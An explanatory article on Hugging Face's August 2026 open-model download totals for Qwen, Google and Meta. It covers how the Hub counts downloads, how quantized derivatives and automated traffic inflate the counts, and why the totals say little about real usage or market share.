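# Hugging Face's August 2026 download figures for Qwen, Google and Meta open models

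## What are Qwen, Gemma and Llama, and where do people download them?

Qwen, Gemma and Llama are families of artificial-intelligence models from Alibaba, Google and Meta. Anyone can copy and run these models, and many people download them from the Hub, a public platform run by the company Hugging Face. On 14 August 2026, Hugging Face published *State of Open Models: Summer 2026 Observations*, which included download totals for each company's models in 2026. CCPIT's *Alibaba's Qwen becomes world's most downloaded open AI model* (2026), a notice from China's trade-promotion council, puts these totals at about 2.045 billion for Qwen, 418 million for Google and 227 million for Meta. At the same time, Alibaba claimed more than 3 billion for Qwen. The meaning of these figures depends on what a model file is, who may upload one to the Hub, and how many copies of the same model other people have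 uploaded there.

### Weights, parameters and "open"

A language model is a very large collection of numbers, called parameters or weights, and a comparatively short program that does arithmetic on them. In training, a company adjusts the numbers over a huge quantity of text until the program continues a prompt sensibly. The numbers don't change after that, and anyone with a copy of the file that stores them has the model.

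The name of a model often includes its number of parameters. Qwen3.6-27B, which Alibaba released in April 2026, has about 27 billion. The software developer Simon Willison (2026), in *Qwen3.6-27B*, gives the size of its files on the Hub as 55.6 gigabytes, or roughly two bytes per parameter. An older and much bigger relative, Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, takes up 807 gigabytes. (The "A17B" means that only 17 billion of its 397 billion parameters are active at any one step, which makes it cheaper to run but no smaller to download.)

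An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download as a file. People can also use a model as a service, in which case the company keeps the file on its own servers. Users send text over the internet and get an answer back, either on a chat website or through an API, which lets one program send requests to another. The company can charge for each request and can change or withdraw the model, but it can't do this with a copy on someone else's machine.

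Many models are available both as hosted services and as downloadable weights. Alibaba Cloud's announcement *Qwen3.6-27B* offered the new model through a chat site, an API (then "coming soon") and weights on Hugging Face and ModelScope, Alibaba's own sharing platform. People who talk to the model on the chat site use Qwen without downloading anything. Alibaba also doesn't release the weights of every model it makes. The same announcement presents Qwen3.6-Plus and Qwen3.6-Max-Preview, from the same generation, as models to use through the API.

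Companies and newspapers often say "open source" where "open-weight" would be more exact. Alibaba's announcement uses both terms for the same model. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* distinguishes between "open-weight and Open Source AI" because the organisation's definition of open-source AI also requires the training code and detailed information about the training data. Few of the popular models would meet that definition. The distinction hardly matters for counting downloads, since people mainly want the weights.

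### The three families

Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce and cloud-computing company, began releasing Qwen's weights in 2023. It was the first major Chinese technology company to release its own large language model to the public, according to the Hangzhou government's *Alibaba's Qwen leads global open-source AI community with 700 million downloads* (2026). Hangzhou is Alibaba's home city, so its government is not a neutral source. *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* (Rai, 2026) reports that the Qwen family now has more than 460 models, by Alibaba's count.

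The list of collections on Alibaba's Hub account helps explain that number. Besides the general models, from Qwen1.5 to Qwen3.6, it includes lines for writing code, mathematics, making images, recognising speech and producing speech. Another line contains embedding models, which turn text into numbers so that software can search it by meaning. One line can include several sizes, and Alibaba gives each size at least one page, so "Qwen" in a download table is closer to a brand than to a single product.

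Google's current open-weight family is Gemma, which the company started in 2024 and keeps separate from Gemini, the closed models behind its own services. A recent member, Gemma 4 31B, is in the same size class as Qwen3.6-27B. Google also published the weights of research models long before Gemma and the chatbot era. BERT, from 2018, helps software classify and search text, and T5, from 2019, treats every language task as turning one text into another. The standard version of BERT has only 110 million parameters, about 1/250 as many as Qwen3.6-27B. *State of Open Source on Hugging Face* (Hugging Face, 2026) notes that people still use models with hundreds of millions of parameters for search, tagging and document processing.

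Under its old name, Facebook, Meta published many research models for text, speech and images. It released the first Llama in 2023. Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model* describes how Meta later seemed to be moving to proprietary models to catch up with OpenAI and Anthropic, then returned to open weights as the cost of running AI rose and business customers wanted control of their models.

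Meta returned to open models on 10 August 2026 with Muse Glimmer. Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) describes a 30-billion-parameter model for people to run on their own machines, under the Apache 2.0 licence, a standard software licence that allows commercial use, changes and redistribution. The Llama licences had Meta's own conditions, including that the very largest companies needed its permission. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Muse Glimmer*, calls them "janky" by comparison. Muse Glimmer appeared only four days before Hugging Face's August report, so Meta's total for the year must come almost entirely from older models.

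### The Hub, its accounts and its repositories

Hugging Face's *Hub documentation* puts the Hub's size at over 3 million models and a million datasets. Each model's files sit in a repository, a folder that keeps earlier versions as well as the current one. The repository's front page, called the "model card", describes the model and how to use it. Every repository belongs to one account, which may be a person's or an organisation's. The account's name forms the first half of the repository's name, so Qwen/Qwen3.6-27B is the repository Qwen3.6-27B in the account Qwen. One company can have several accounts, and Meta put Muse Glimmer under a new one, meta-models.

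Hugging Face's guide for beginners shows that creating a repository takes a login and a short web form. A hobbyist's upload gets the same kind of page as Alibaba's. In its spring survey, Hugging Face found that about half of all models had fewer than 200 total downloads, while the 200 most popular models accounted for 49.6 percent of all downloads.

Hugging Face's *Downloading models* gives a one-line command for downloading a model, "hf download" followed by the repository's name, and explains how to copy a whole repository with Git, a tool programmers use to track versions of their code. Perhaps more often, developers write the repository's name into a program, and a software library downloads the files from the Hub when the program runs. Qwen's page for its 27-billion-parameter model has a few lines of sample code that do this with the name "Qwen/Qwen3.6-27B".

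A company that starts the same program on a hundred new machines can fetch the model's files a hundred times without anyone opening the model's page, while a person who keeps the files on a laptop may fetch them once and use them for a year. Hugging Face warns that automated systems inflate the download counts of small models. Hugging Face's counting rule determines how many of these fetches register as downloads.

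Besides the Hub, people can download the same Qwen weights from ModelScope, which is used mainly in China. The Chinese code-hosting site GitCode also mirrors at least one of Qwen's repositories.

### From Alibaba's upload to a stranger's copy

Alibaba's Hub account, Qwen, holds the popular model Qwen3.6-27B in one repository and a compressed version, Qwen3.6-27B-FP8, in another. The compression method, quantization, stores each weight with fewer digits. FP8 uses one byte (eight bits) per weight instead of the original's two, so the model needs about half the memory. Alibaba says the two versions perform nearly identically. On the Hub, the FP8 version is called a derivative, meaning a model made from another, and the original is its base model. Alibaba's page lists 5.33 million downloads for the original and 5.69 million for the FP8 version.

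Half of 55.6 gigabytes is still too much for most personal computers. People who want to run a model at home usually look for a GGUF file, but Alibaba's Qwen3.6 collection has none. The format puts the weights and the information needed to run them in a single file, and it supports many degrees of quantization. Hugging Face's *GGUF* explains that the memory saved by quantization makes large models feasible on local machines.

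Other people supplied the missing files. One of the best known suppliers is Unsloth, which Hugging Face, as quoted by Constellation Research, describes as a community account for quantized builds and builds ready for further training. On 22 April 2026 Willison tried Unsloth's 16.8-gigabyte GGUF copy of Qwen3.6-27B, which was less than a third the size of the original and used a little under five bits per weight. The first time he ran it, a single command downloaded Alibaba's model from Unsloth's repository on the Hub rather than from Alibaba's.

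A hobbyist called mradermacher offers 23 more versions in *Qwen3.6-27B-i1-GGUF*, ranging from 7.2 to 22.2 gigabytes. To help people choose, the smallest is marked "for the desperate" and a 16.6-gigabyte version "fast, recommended". The hobbyist does this work in their free time, on a company's servers. This repository has its own counter, which showed 11,409 downloads in the preceding month. Its page also has a family tree of the model, which includes 288 quantized versions of Qwen3.6-27B.

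Some uploaders make their copies from another uploader's copy. For example, enginetown made the three GGUF files in *Qwen3.6-27B-Calibrated* from Unsloth's version. Atomic Chat, by contrast, stresses that it made *Qwen3.6-27B-GGUF* from Alibaba's original weights.

Quantized copies are only one kind of derivative. Hugging Face's *Model Cards* lists three others:

- a finetune, which somebody has trained further, for instance on medical or legal text;
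- an adapter, a small set of extra weights that works only together with its base model;
- a merge, which blends the weights of two or more models into one.

The Hub builds a model's family tree from a field on each derivative's model card, where the uploader enters the name of the base model. If the uploader leaves the field empty or fills it in wrongly, the derivative isn't linked to its base model. Hugging Face also advises people to put quantized versions in a separate repository, so downloads of a single model are split across many counters.

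So there are two reasonable ways to count "Qwen" downloads. Counting by uploader credits each download to the account that holds the repository, so Willison's download counts for Unsloth. Counting by origin credits the maker of the base model, so the same download counts for Alibaba. The choice may affect some companies more than others. Meta uploaded GGUF versions of Muse Glimmer itself, so downloads of those count for Meta under either method, while downloads of a GGUF copy of Qwen3.6-27B count for Alibaba only by origin.

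Copies republished by independent developers could account for many downloads. Hugging Face reports that independent developers' share of downloads rose from 17 percent before 2022 to 39 percent in 2025, and describes individuals and small groups who quantize, adapt and redistribute other people's models. The 39 percent also includes models that independent developers created themselves.

### Why companies and governments watch the figures

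A copy of Qwen3.6-27B can run without an internet connection, and Alibaba receives no data when it does. An API provider can count the requests it serves, but the publisher of an open-weight model knows mostly how often people downloaded the files. That is a large part of why download counts get so much attention.

Downloads matter commercially because developers build on the models they download. Rai describes a loop in which more users lead to more derivatives, which bring in more users. Rai doesn't measure this loop, but Alibaba has good reason to want one because it sells cloud computing and distributes Qwen through its cloud to business customers in regions including Southeast Asia and Africa. Hugging Face's *The Future of the Global Open-Source AI Ecosystem* describes how Alibaba has combined its models, chips, platforms and applications into one system. A developer who starts with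 a free Qwen model may end up paying for other parts of that system. Alibaba has also said it wants to charge the heaviest users of the open models, according to TNW's *Qwen is the world's most downloaded open model, by a smaller margin*.

Open weights appeal to governments partly because they offer independence. A ministry can train an open-weight model further on local data, under its own country's laws, and run it on domestic hardware. Hugging Face gives the example of South Korea, which in 2025 named five national champions to build competitive models. But a country that runs someone else's open model still depends on the developer for the next version, so the nationality of the popular models has become a political matter. *Beyond DeepSeek*, a Stanford HAI policy brief, calls Chinese open-weight models "unavoidable" in global competition.

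Both sides use this in argument. Mark Zuckerberg published a 6,500-word essay alongside Meta's release of Muse Glimmer, and *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* (Nolan, 2026) reports his complaint that American restrictions benefit foreign labs. Chinese public bodies publicise Qwen's download totals as a national success. But TNW reports that Beijing has also been considering limits on foreign access to the country's best models, which would reduce their reach abroad.

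## What did the Hugging Face report of 14 August 2026 count?

*State of Open Models: Summer 2026 Observations* is a post on Hugging Face's company blog that analyses activity on the company's own platform. Press accounts credit the company and name no individual authors. The earlier spring survey had four: Avijit Ghosh, Lucie-Aimée Kaffee, Yacine Jernite and Irene Solaiman. Hugging Face wanted that survey to give "a holistic view of the ecosystem", and the summer report is similarly broad. The AI Wire's short summary of the report, *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), mentions the size of the largest new models, the labs and chip makers that publish them, the models people download and "like", the derivatives they make, and the coding agents that now use the Hub directly.

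Hugging Face's announcement on X, which traeai's *The State of Open Models, Summer 2026* (2026) reproduces, lists four points: the largest models are growing, small ones still dominate, Qwen leads among models that people run on their own machines, and agents are becoming a major force on the Hub. The announcement does not highlight the companies' download totals, which probably became the news because Alibaba announced its own, larger number at the same time.

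Hugging Face runs the servers that send out the files, so nobody is better placed to count requests to the Hub. eWeek's *Alibaba’s Qwen Passes 3 Billion Downloads, Ahead of Meta and Google* calls the result "independently measured", which is fair in that it doesn't come from Alibaba. But Hugging Face is describing its own business, and it gains if the Hub looks busy and important, though it has no obvious reason to prefer Qwen to Google's models.

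### The three totals

| | Downloads from the Hub in 2026 (millions) | Qwen's total divided by this one |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 2,045 | 1 |
| Google | 418 | 4.9 |
| Meta | 227 | 9.0 |
| Google and Meta together | 645 | 3.2 |

The year in the table is the year of the download, so a 2021 model downloaded in March 2026 counts the same as one released that week.

The Next Web (TNW) gives a second, slightly higher figure for Qwen of 2,061 million downloads, "including every repository". *Qwen обошла модели Meta и Google по загрузкам* (Darth Sahara, 2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, gives the same figure but doesn't explain which repositories the lower one leaves out. The difference is 16 million downloads, less than one percent, and raises Qwen's lead over Meta only from 9.0 to 9.1 times.

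These gaps are too wide for a small counting error to close. Hugging Face would have had to miss about 80 percent of the downloads of Google's models for Google to be level with Qwen. A different counting rule could change the gaps more, because it might add or remove whole groups of repositories.

### Six months or seven?

Several news reports give the period as six months, which seems to come from coverage of Alibaba's claim. Fortune (2026) used "the past six months" for Alibaba's figure of 3 billion, but gave the Google and Meta totals for 2026. *Alibaba’s open-source AI model Qwen overtakes Meta, Google to claim top spot* (Zhang, 2026), an article in the Chinese newspaper Global Times, then placed Google's 418 million and Meta's 227 million "in the same period" as the 3 billion and credited all three numbers to Hugging Face.

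The three totals probably cover seven months, from January to the end of July. eWeek gives them for "the first seven months of 2026", and the rest of the report's data fit that period. 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*, a Chinese article whose title includes "the past 7 months", describes a month-by-month comparison of the largest Chinese and American models, in which the American ones stayed below 130 billion parameters in five of the seven months. The AI Wire dates the data "January through August", which could fit a count that stopped at the beginning of August.

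Downloads of all-MiniLM-L6-v2, the most downloaded model on the Hub, offer a rough check on how many months the report covers. The report gives the model 1.55 billion downloads for the period. Cloudsmith (2026), a company that sells software for distributing code, recorded 142 million for January. Friedman, in *Reading Hugging Face’s Download Distribution as a Signal About Compute Markets*, found 255.4 million on 9 July, presumably for the preceding month, since that is what the Hub's pages normally show. In late August, morinaga (2026), in *all-MiniLM-L6-v2 has 256M downloads*, reported almost the same number as Friedman. The report's total averages 221 million a month over seven months, which is between the January and July figures, but 258 million over six, which is higher than all three monthly figures.

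The choice changes the monthly averages by about a sixth:

| | Average per month over seven months (millions) | Average per month over six months (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 292 | 341 |
| Google | 60 | 70 |
| Meta | 32 | 38 |

The ratios between the companies stay the same either way, as long as all three totals cover the same months. Problems arise when someone compares monthly averages from different sources, or compares Alibaba's number for one period with Hugging Face's numbers for another.

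### How much of the Hub is this?

The number of public model repositories on the Hub rose from 2.43 million in January to 2.96 million in August. Hardly anyone downloads most of these models.

The AI Wire reports that 1.5 percent of the repositories, roughly 44,000, account for 99.2 percent of all downloads. The other 2.9 million share the remaining 0.8 percent. In the same data, 85.6 percent of models have fewer than 200 lifetime downloads.

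This last figure is hard to reconcile with the spring survey, in which Hugging Face reported that about half of models had fewer than 200 downloads. Because a model's lifetime download count can't fall, the share would have risen only to about 60 percent even if none of the 530,000 or so models added since January had been downloaded. The two reports probably used different data or definitions, so the jump isn't evidence that downloads on the Hub suddenly became more unequal.

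Downloads are concentrated even among the most popular models. Friedman found that the top ten of the 3,000 most downloaded models received 24.8 percent of the group's downloads, the top 100 received 53.4 percent and the top 500 received 79.1 percent. One model, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, received 9.1 percent.

Friedman's numbers also allow a rough estimate of the three companies' shares of Hub downloads. If 255.4 million downloads were 9.1 percent of the group's total, the total was about 2.8 billion. Qwen's average of 292 million a month equals about a tenth of that, Google's about 2 percent and Meta's a little over 1 percent. The comparison is loose because it sets a seven-month average against a single snapshot, and because some of the companies' downloads belong to models outside the top 3,000. But it suggests that most downloads from the Hub go to models not counted in the three companies' totals.

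No model published in 2026 reached the top 25 by downloads, and thirteen of the 25 date from 2022. Hugging Face also ranked repositories by likes, which users give by clicking a button on a model's page. Only one repository appears in both top 25s. theCUBE Research's *State of Open Models in 2026*, a commentary by industry analysts, attributes this small overlap to likes arriving in the weeks around a launch, while downloads build up around older, stable models that developers already use in working software.

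### The small model at the top

The clearest case is all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a text-matching model from 2021. It has 5,156 likes, and its 1.55 billion downloads in seven months equal three quarters of the total for all Qwen models and 2.4 times the combined total for Google and Meta. The repository belongs to an account called sentence-transformers, not to any of the three companies.

all-MiniLM-L6-v2 can't hold a conversation or write anything. It is an embedding model, and it turns each piece of text into a list of 384 numbers. Training has arranged these lists so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers.

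Suppose a shop wants to let customers search its help pages. A program first runs every page through the model and stores the resulting lists. When a customer types "my parcel never came", the program runs the question through the same model and looks for the stored lists closest to the new one. A page called "Missing deliveries" should come out near the top, even though it shares no words with the question, so an ordinary keyword search could miss it.

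The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity. For two lists *a* and *b*, it is

cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|)

To get the top line, the program multiplies the first number of *a* by the first number of *b*, the second by the second, and so on, then adds the results. The bottom line divides by the lengths of the two lists, so that only their direction matters. For example, (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a similarity of 24/25, or 0.96, while (3, 4) and (4, −3) have a similarity of 0. The shop's search puts the page most similar to the question first.

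Many chatbots that answer questions about a company's documents also begin this way. An embedding model such as all-MiniLM-L6-v2 finds the relevant passages, and a larger language model such as a Qwen model reads them and writes the answer. The same program may therefore use both.

An average of 1.55 billion downloads over seven months is about 85 every second. That kind of traffic comes from programs, not people clicking on a web page. Much software runs in temporary environments that start out empty, so a program has to download the model again in each new one, and companies may create and delete thousands of them. Programmers also run automatic tests each time they change their code, and a test on a clean machine may download the model again.

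Repeated downloads of this model are easy to ignore because it is so small. It has 23 million parameters, compared with 27 billion for Qwen3.6-27B. At four bytes per parameter, its weights take up about 90 megabytes, which can be downloaded again in a few seconds. Someone who had to download Qwen3.6-27B's 55.6 gigabytes every time would soon keep a copy.

Developers also have a reason not to switch, because lists from different embedding models aren't comparable. A company that changes models has to run all its documents through the new one. *NeuML, 파라미터 840개부터 시작하는 초소형 검색 임베딩 모델 Atto 공개* (2026), a Korean post about a new set of tiny embedding models, describes all-MiniLM-L6-v2 as still the reference point for developers who work with offline devices or servers without graphics chips. It is no longer the best of its size. A new model with 28 million parameters from the software company NeuML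 averaged 0.5138 on three search tests, against 0.4802 for all-MiniLM-L6-v2. NeuML ran the tests itself, but it isn't surprising that a five-year-old model now has better alternatives.

AI World, which publishes charts of Hugging Face's data, notes that people sometimes download a model many times to push up its count. It points to a different ranking, in *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025), which counts each user only once per model. The four people who wrote the spring survey also worked on that study. In its ranking, much larger models such as DeepSeek-R1 are very popular.

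A single model of this kind can greatly change a company's total. If all-MiniLM-L6-v2 had been Google's, Google would have had about 1.97 billion downloads in the same period, even with its chat models no more popular than they are now. Qwen's lead would have been 4 percent instead of nearly fivefold.

### What the Hub can't see

According to The AI Wire, Hugging Face warned readers of the report that activity on the Hub covers downloads, likes and derivatives, and does not measure API usage, private deployments or overall market share. Darth Sahara adds that the figures also leave out models distributed on other platforms.

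The figures exclude API usage because people who use a hosted model don't download it. They also exclude closed models such as Google's Gemini, so Google's 418 million downloads don't measure how many people use Google's AI.

Private deployments are copies that an organisation runs on its own machines. A bank might download a model once, store it on an internal server and let ten thousand employees use it every day, but the Hub's statistics would include at most that one download. A small start-up could easily add more to the count if its badly configured test system repeatedly downloads the model.

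Market share can't be calculated from downloads, because they provide neither a total for the whole market, including closed models, nor a common unit for comparing models, such as money or the amount of text processed. Friedman similarly points out that a concentration of downloads on a few models doesn't mean that spending on computing is concentrated in the same proportions. One download of a large model can lead to months of use on expensive chips, which may be far more computing than results from a million downloads of an embedding model.

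Cloudsmith calls download counts "the most reliable metric for real-world utility", arguing that they represent models developers are building into working software. Downloads are better evidence of use than likes, since software that keeps fetching a model is probably doing something with it. But they are much weaker evidence of how much people use one model compared with another. Hugging Face blurred this distinction when it wrote on X that small models "still dominate real-world usage".

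Moonshot, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, shows the problem most clearly. theCUBE Research puts Qwen's downloads at about 55 times Moonshot's, which would leave Moonshot with some 37 million. The analysts say this shows the difference between publishing a powerful model and building an ecosystem around one. But Moonshot publishes almost nothing with fewer than 70 billion parameters, and few people own a machine that could run a model that large. The 37 million excludes anyone who uses Kimi through a paid service instead.

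## How does Hugging Face decide what is one download?

Hugging Face measures a model's downloads by counting requests for one or a few chosen files in its repository. Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats* calls these "query files". Requests for other files are ignored because a model usually has many files, and counting them all would make one download look like many.

### One small file stands for the whole model

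Developers usually split very large weights, such as the 55.6 gigabytes of Qwen3.6-27B, into several files called shards. A program that loads a model with 15 shards requests all 15, along with some small files that describe the model. One of these is config.json, which records the model's structure, such as its number of layers. The program needs this information before it can use the weights, and a repository normally has only one config.json, so Hugging Face uses it as the query file by default. The request for config.json adds one download, and the 15 requests for shards add none.

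Hugging Face's servers count downloads as they answer requests. The user's computer sends nothing extra for the count, and nobody has to click a download button.

Hugging Face counts both GET requests, which retrieve the file itself, and HEAD requests, which retrieve only information about the file, such as its size and version. A program can therefore add a download to Qwen3.6-27B's total by checking whether config.json has changed, without receiving any of the model's weights.

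The rule also misses some real downloads, so a model's counter can stay at zero while people use it. *Why is the monthly download count for my uploaded models still showing*, a discussion on Hugging Face's forum, gives two common causes. Some repositories contain no file that the rule covers, and some programs fetch the weights directly without requesting the query file.

### Different software, different rules

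The makers of a software library can replace the default with a rule of their own. The code for most of these rules is public, and anyone can propose a change to it. The main variants in Hugging Face's documentation are:

| Type of repository | Requests that count |
|---|---|
| Default | config.json, config.yaml, hyperparams.yaml or meta.yaml |
| NeMo, a library for speech and language models | every file ending in .nemo |
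| GGUF | every GGUF file |
| Diffusers, a library for image generators | model_index.json, and weight files outside subfolders |

GGUF needs its own rule because each file is a complete model, and someone who wants one rarely needs anything else from the repository. Most people download a single file, which adds one to the count. But someone who copies mradermacher's whole repository, which has 23 versions of Qwen3.6-27B, adds 23. Hugging Face acknowledges this double counting and accepts it because it is uncommon.

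These differences make it risky to compare models that run on different software. In Friedman's July snapshot of the 3,000 most downloaded models, the Transformers library accounted for 55.4 percent of downloads and Sentence Transformers for 26.8 percent. Friedman warns that the different counting rules may affect these shares.

### What a saved copy does to the count

Hugging Face's *Source code for huggingface_hub.file_download* shows that its download library keeps files in a cache, a folder on the user's own disk. The next program that needs the same model can read it from there, so a program that loads the model every morning doesn't transfer 55.6 gigabytes each time.

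Loading a cached model often adds to the download count, even though the cache saves a lot of data transfer. Unless the user has switched to offline mode or asked for one exact version, the library normally sends a HEAD request first to check whether the copy on disk is current. Hugging Face counts that request as a download if it is for a query file.

Read literally, the rule might count a first download twice, because the library sends a HEAD request for config.json and then a GET request for the same file. The documentation doesn't explain whether the servers merge the two. Hugging Face's *Datasets Download Stats* explains that, for datasets, all files requested from one internet address within five minutes count as a single download, but the documentation for models mentions no such window.

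In an older forum thread, *How are downloads calculated for a model in the hub*, jodiak asked why a newly uploaded private model already had about 11 downloads when its owner had only looked at its page. The reply was that Hugging Face's own hosted service loaded the model in the background, which raised the counter. The company said it would see whether it could exclude such loads.

### A test suite and a million users

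Suppose a software company tests its product automatically whenever a programmer changes the code. It runs 200 tests a day, each on a fresh machine with an empty cache, and each test loads a small Qwen model. If each load counts as one download, the company adds 200 downloads a day, or 6,000 in 30 days. Only a few programmers benefit, and they may care only that the model loads, not about its output.

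A second company downloads the same model once, keeps it running on its own server and uses it to answer questions from a million customers. It adds one download. (If the server restarts every night and checks for a new version each time, it adds about 30 a month.)

A fairer method might count each user at most once a day. The table adds a group of 500 hobbyists who each download the model once, and assumes that all the test machines look like a single user:

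| | People who use the model | Ordinary count, 30 days | At most one per user per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test suite | a few | 6,000 | 30 |
| Company with one server | 1,000,000 | 1 | 1 |
| Hobbyists | 500 | 500 | 500 |

With the daily limit, the test suite adds far fewer downloads than the hobbyists do, but the count still leaves out the company's million customers, because they never contact the Hub. The five-minute window used for datasets wouldn't lower the test suite's count much. Two hundred tests spread evenly over a day start about seven minutes apart, so each would still count.

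From January to the end of July, the test suite would add 42,400 downloads. About 5,400 such test suites would produce 227 million downloads, Meta's total for the period. That number of test suites is large but not implausible for software that companies use worldwide.

### The 30-day count and the all-time count

The download count on a model's page normally covers the last 30 days. Each day the count adds the newest day and drops the oldest, so it can go down as well as up. Hugging Face also keeps an all-time count, which starts when the repository is created, but a program has to request it specifically.

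If the company in the example stopped its tests at the end of June, the all-time count would stay at 36,200, but the 30-day count would fall from 6,000 to zero by the end of July. Someone looking only at the model's page in August would see no sign of the tests.

Neither number directly gives a total for seven months of 2026. To get one, an outsider has to save the all-time count in January and subtract it from the count in late July. Hugging Face can instead add up its own daily records. It also sells publishers access to the records for their own repositories. Hugging Face's *Publisher Analytics* describes a file with the number of downloads for each day and repository, and states that the figures "are not deduplicated by user".

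Subtracting all-time counts has a further problem, which *downloadsAllTime decreasing day-over-day for multiple public models* (2026) documents. The user who started this forum discussion saved the all-time counts of popular models every day and found that some had fallen in June:

| | 8 June | 13 June | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 19,704,972 | 18,001,904 | −8.6% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 11,183,510 | 10,782,371 | −3.6% |
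| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 6,692,783 | 5,999,035 | −10.4% |

An all-time download count should never fall. Hugging Face's staff replied that falling counts were a known issue and that the team was working on it, but didn't give a cause. Another participant suggested several possible causes, including a late correction, the removal of bot traffic and a bug. If the company revised counts downward across the Hub, that might help explain why the August report found so many more models with fewer than 200 lifetime downloads than the spring survey did.

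Qwen would still lead despite errors of this size. If its 2026 total were 10 percent too high and the other two totals were correct, Qwen would still have 4.4 times as many downloads as Google.

### Twenty times fewer downloads

Repeat downloads matter far more. *Economies of Open Intelligence*, by Longpre and colleagues, used Hugging Face's internal records from June 2020 to August 2025 and counted only one download per user per day. A user who downloaded daily for 30 days would add 30 to the count, but 200 requests from one user in a single day would add only one.

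The study also left out models with fewer than 200 downloads in total, and models that were no longer public when the researchers collected the data. This reduced the number of models from 1.88 million to 851,000. They had 2.2 billion downloads between them in five years, only slightly more than the 2.045 billion that the August report gives Qwen alone for part of 2026. (The introduction to the study gives 1.7 billion unique downloads for the whole Hub, and doesn't explain the difference.)

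Qwen's seven-month figure and the study's five-year total for the entire Hub count different things, so they don't show that Qwen matched the whole Hub. *Model statistics of the 50 most downloaded entities on Hugging Face* (2025), a community article on the site, added up the ordinary all-time counts on 1 October 2025 and got 45.4 billion, about 20 times the study's total for nearly the same period.

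Leaving out the small models explains almost none of this gap, because the 851,000 remaining models had 97.6 percent of all downloads. The article's data ran a little later, which explains only a small part. Most of the other 43 billion must therefore be repeat requests by the same users on the same day.

The study doesn't define a "user" precisely. The detailed request logs that Hugging Face sells to large customers identify logged-in users by a scrambled account number and everyone else by a scrambled internet address. If the study used something similar, it would count a whole office behind one address as one user. Rented cloud machines with 200 different addresses would count as 200 users, and all 6,000 of the test suite's downloads in the example would still count. So even the 2.2 billion figure may include a lot of automated traffic.

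Longpre and colleagues added a second filter to their rankings, evidently because they were worried about this. It counts a download only if the model was less than a year old at the time. They argue that many downloads of old models come from outdated software that keeps loading them without really using them. Their example is OPT-125M, a small language model from Meta. vLLM, a popular program for running language models, automatically downloads it during its own tests, although hardly anyone uses it for anything else.

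The second filter is stricter than the first, and sometimes unfair. If a search engine has used all-MiniLM-L6-v2 every day since 2021, that is real use, even though the model is old. But without such a filter, a forgotten test script counts for more than thousands of people trying a new model.

Together, the two filters change the rankings a great deal. The account sentence-transformers, which holds all-MiniLM-L6-v2, is the most downloaded on the Hub in the community article's ordinary counts but isn't in the study's all-time top ten. DeepSeek ranks 42nd in the article and tenth in the study.

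### Which count did the August report use?

The published accounts of the August report don't say whether Hugging Face removed repeat downloads from the company totals. Judging by the figures, it appears that it didn't.

The report's 1.55 billion downloads for all-MiniLM-L6-v2 are in line with the model's public 30-day counts. They don't fit a method that counts one download per user per day, because this model's downloads alone would then equal 70 percent of the study's five-year total for the whole Hub. The public counts from one day in July don't fit that method either, because Friedman's 3,000 models had 2.81 billion downloads in 30 days, more than the study found in five years.

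Hugging Face probably used the same method for the companies as for all-MiniLM-L6-v2, since the report doesn't mention a second method and Qwen's total also looks like an ordinary count. Applying the average ratio of about 20 to 1 would leave Qwen with roughly 100 million downloads in 2026, Google with 20 million and Meta with 11 million. These figures are illustrations rather than estimates, because some models get far more repeat requests than others, but they give a better idea than the headline totals of how many separate users there might be.

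Hugging Face has the records to publish such figures itself. Alibaba, Google and Meta could also calculate their own if they paid for the request logs.

### Spikes, late counts and coding agents

Hugging Face's counters have also failed in simpler ways. The forum discussion about falling counts lists several earlier cases, including one in June 2025 when staff confirmed a bug in updating both the 30-day and all-time counts. If a counter stops for a week and then catches up, a daily chart shows no downloads that week and then a spike, even if people downloaded the model at a steady rate. A seven-month total would mostly be unaffected by a delay like this, unless it fell at the beginning or end of the period. In April 2026, some models made for a library called mflux showed zero downloads, apparently because of the library's counting rule, a problem that would not resolve with time.

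Real traffic can also rise suddenly, and the community article's figures imply that Qwen's did. On 1 October 2025, the five Chinese publishers in the top 50 had 1.9 billion all-time downloads. Alibaba was one of the five but not the largest, so it had less than half of the total, or less than 950 million. The Qwen account made up 81.5 percent of Alibaba's downloads, which is less than 775 million since the account opened in 2023. The August report gives Qwen more than two and a half times that number in the first seven months of 2026.

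Part of this must be real growth, as Alibaba released two new generations of Qwen in the meantime. Qwen was also growing quickly before that. Using public data, AI World counted more than 750 million downloads in 2025 for the smaller Qwen2.5 models alone. But a few companies that put a small Qwen model into widely used software could add as many downloads as a great many new users. The August total may also include downloads from repositories outside Qwen's main account.

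Coding agents are a newer source of automated traffic. These AI programs, such as Anthropic's Claude Code, write and run software for a user, and they can search the Hub and fetch models without the user visiting it. Requests they make through Hugging Face's library carry a label with the agent's name. Hugging Face publishes each agent's share of this traffic and puts the total at "tens of millions of requests so far".

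Even 100 million requests from agents would equal less than 4 percent of one month's downloads of the top 3,000 models, and many of those requests are searches or uploads, which don't count as downloads. But the label may miss some of the agents' influence. If an agent writes a program that loads a Qwen model and the user then runs it every day, the later requests probably look like any other program's.

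Agent traffic is also erratic. The AI Wire reports that Claude Code's share was 67.8 percent in April, 6.4 percent in May and 44.4 percent in July. Because Hugging Face publishes shares and not amounts, it isn't clear whether Claude Code's traffic fell sharply in May or another agent's rose sharply.

### Would these errors affect the three companies equally?

A fault that stops every counter for a day should reduce all three totals by about the same proportion, but repeat downloads may inflate some totals more than others. For Google to match Qwen after repeat downloads were removed, each user of a Qwen model would have to make about 4.9 times as many repeat requests as each user of a Google model. For Meta to match Qwen, the ratio would have to be 9.

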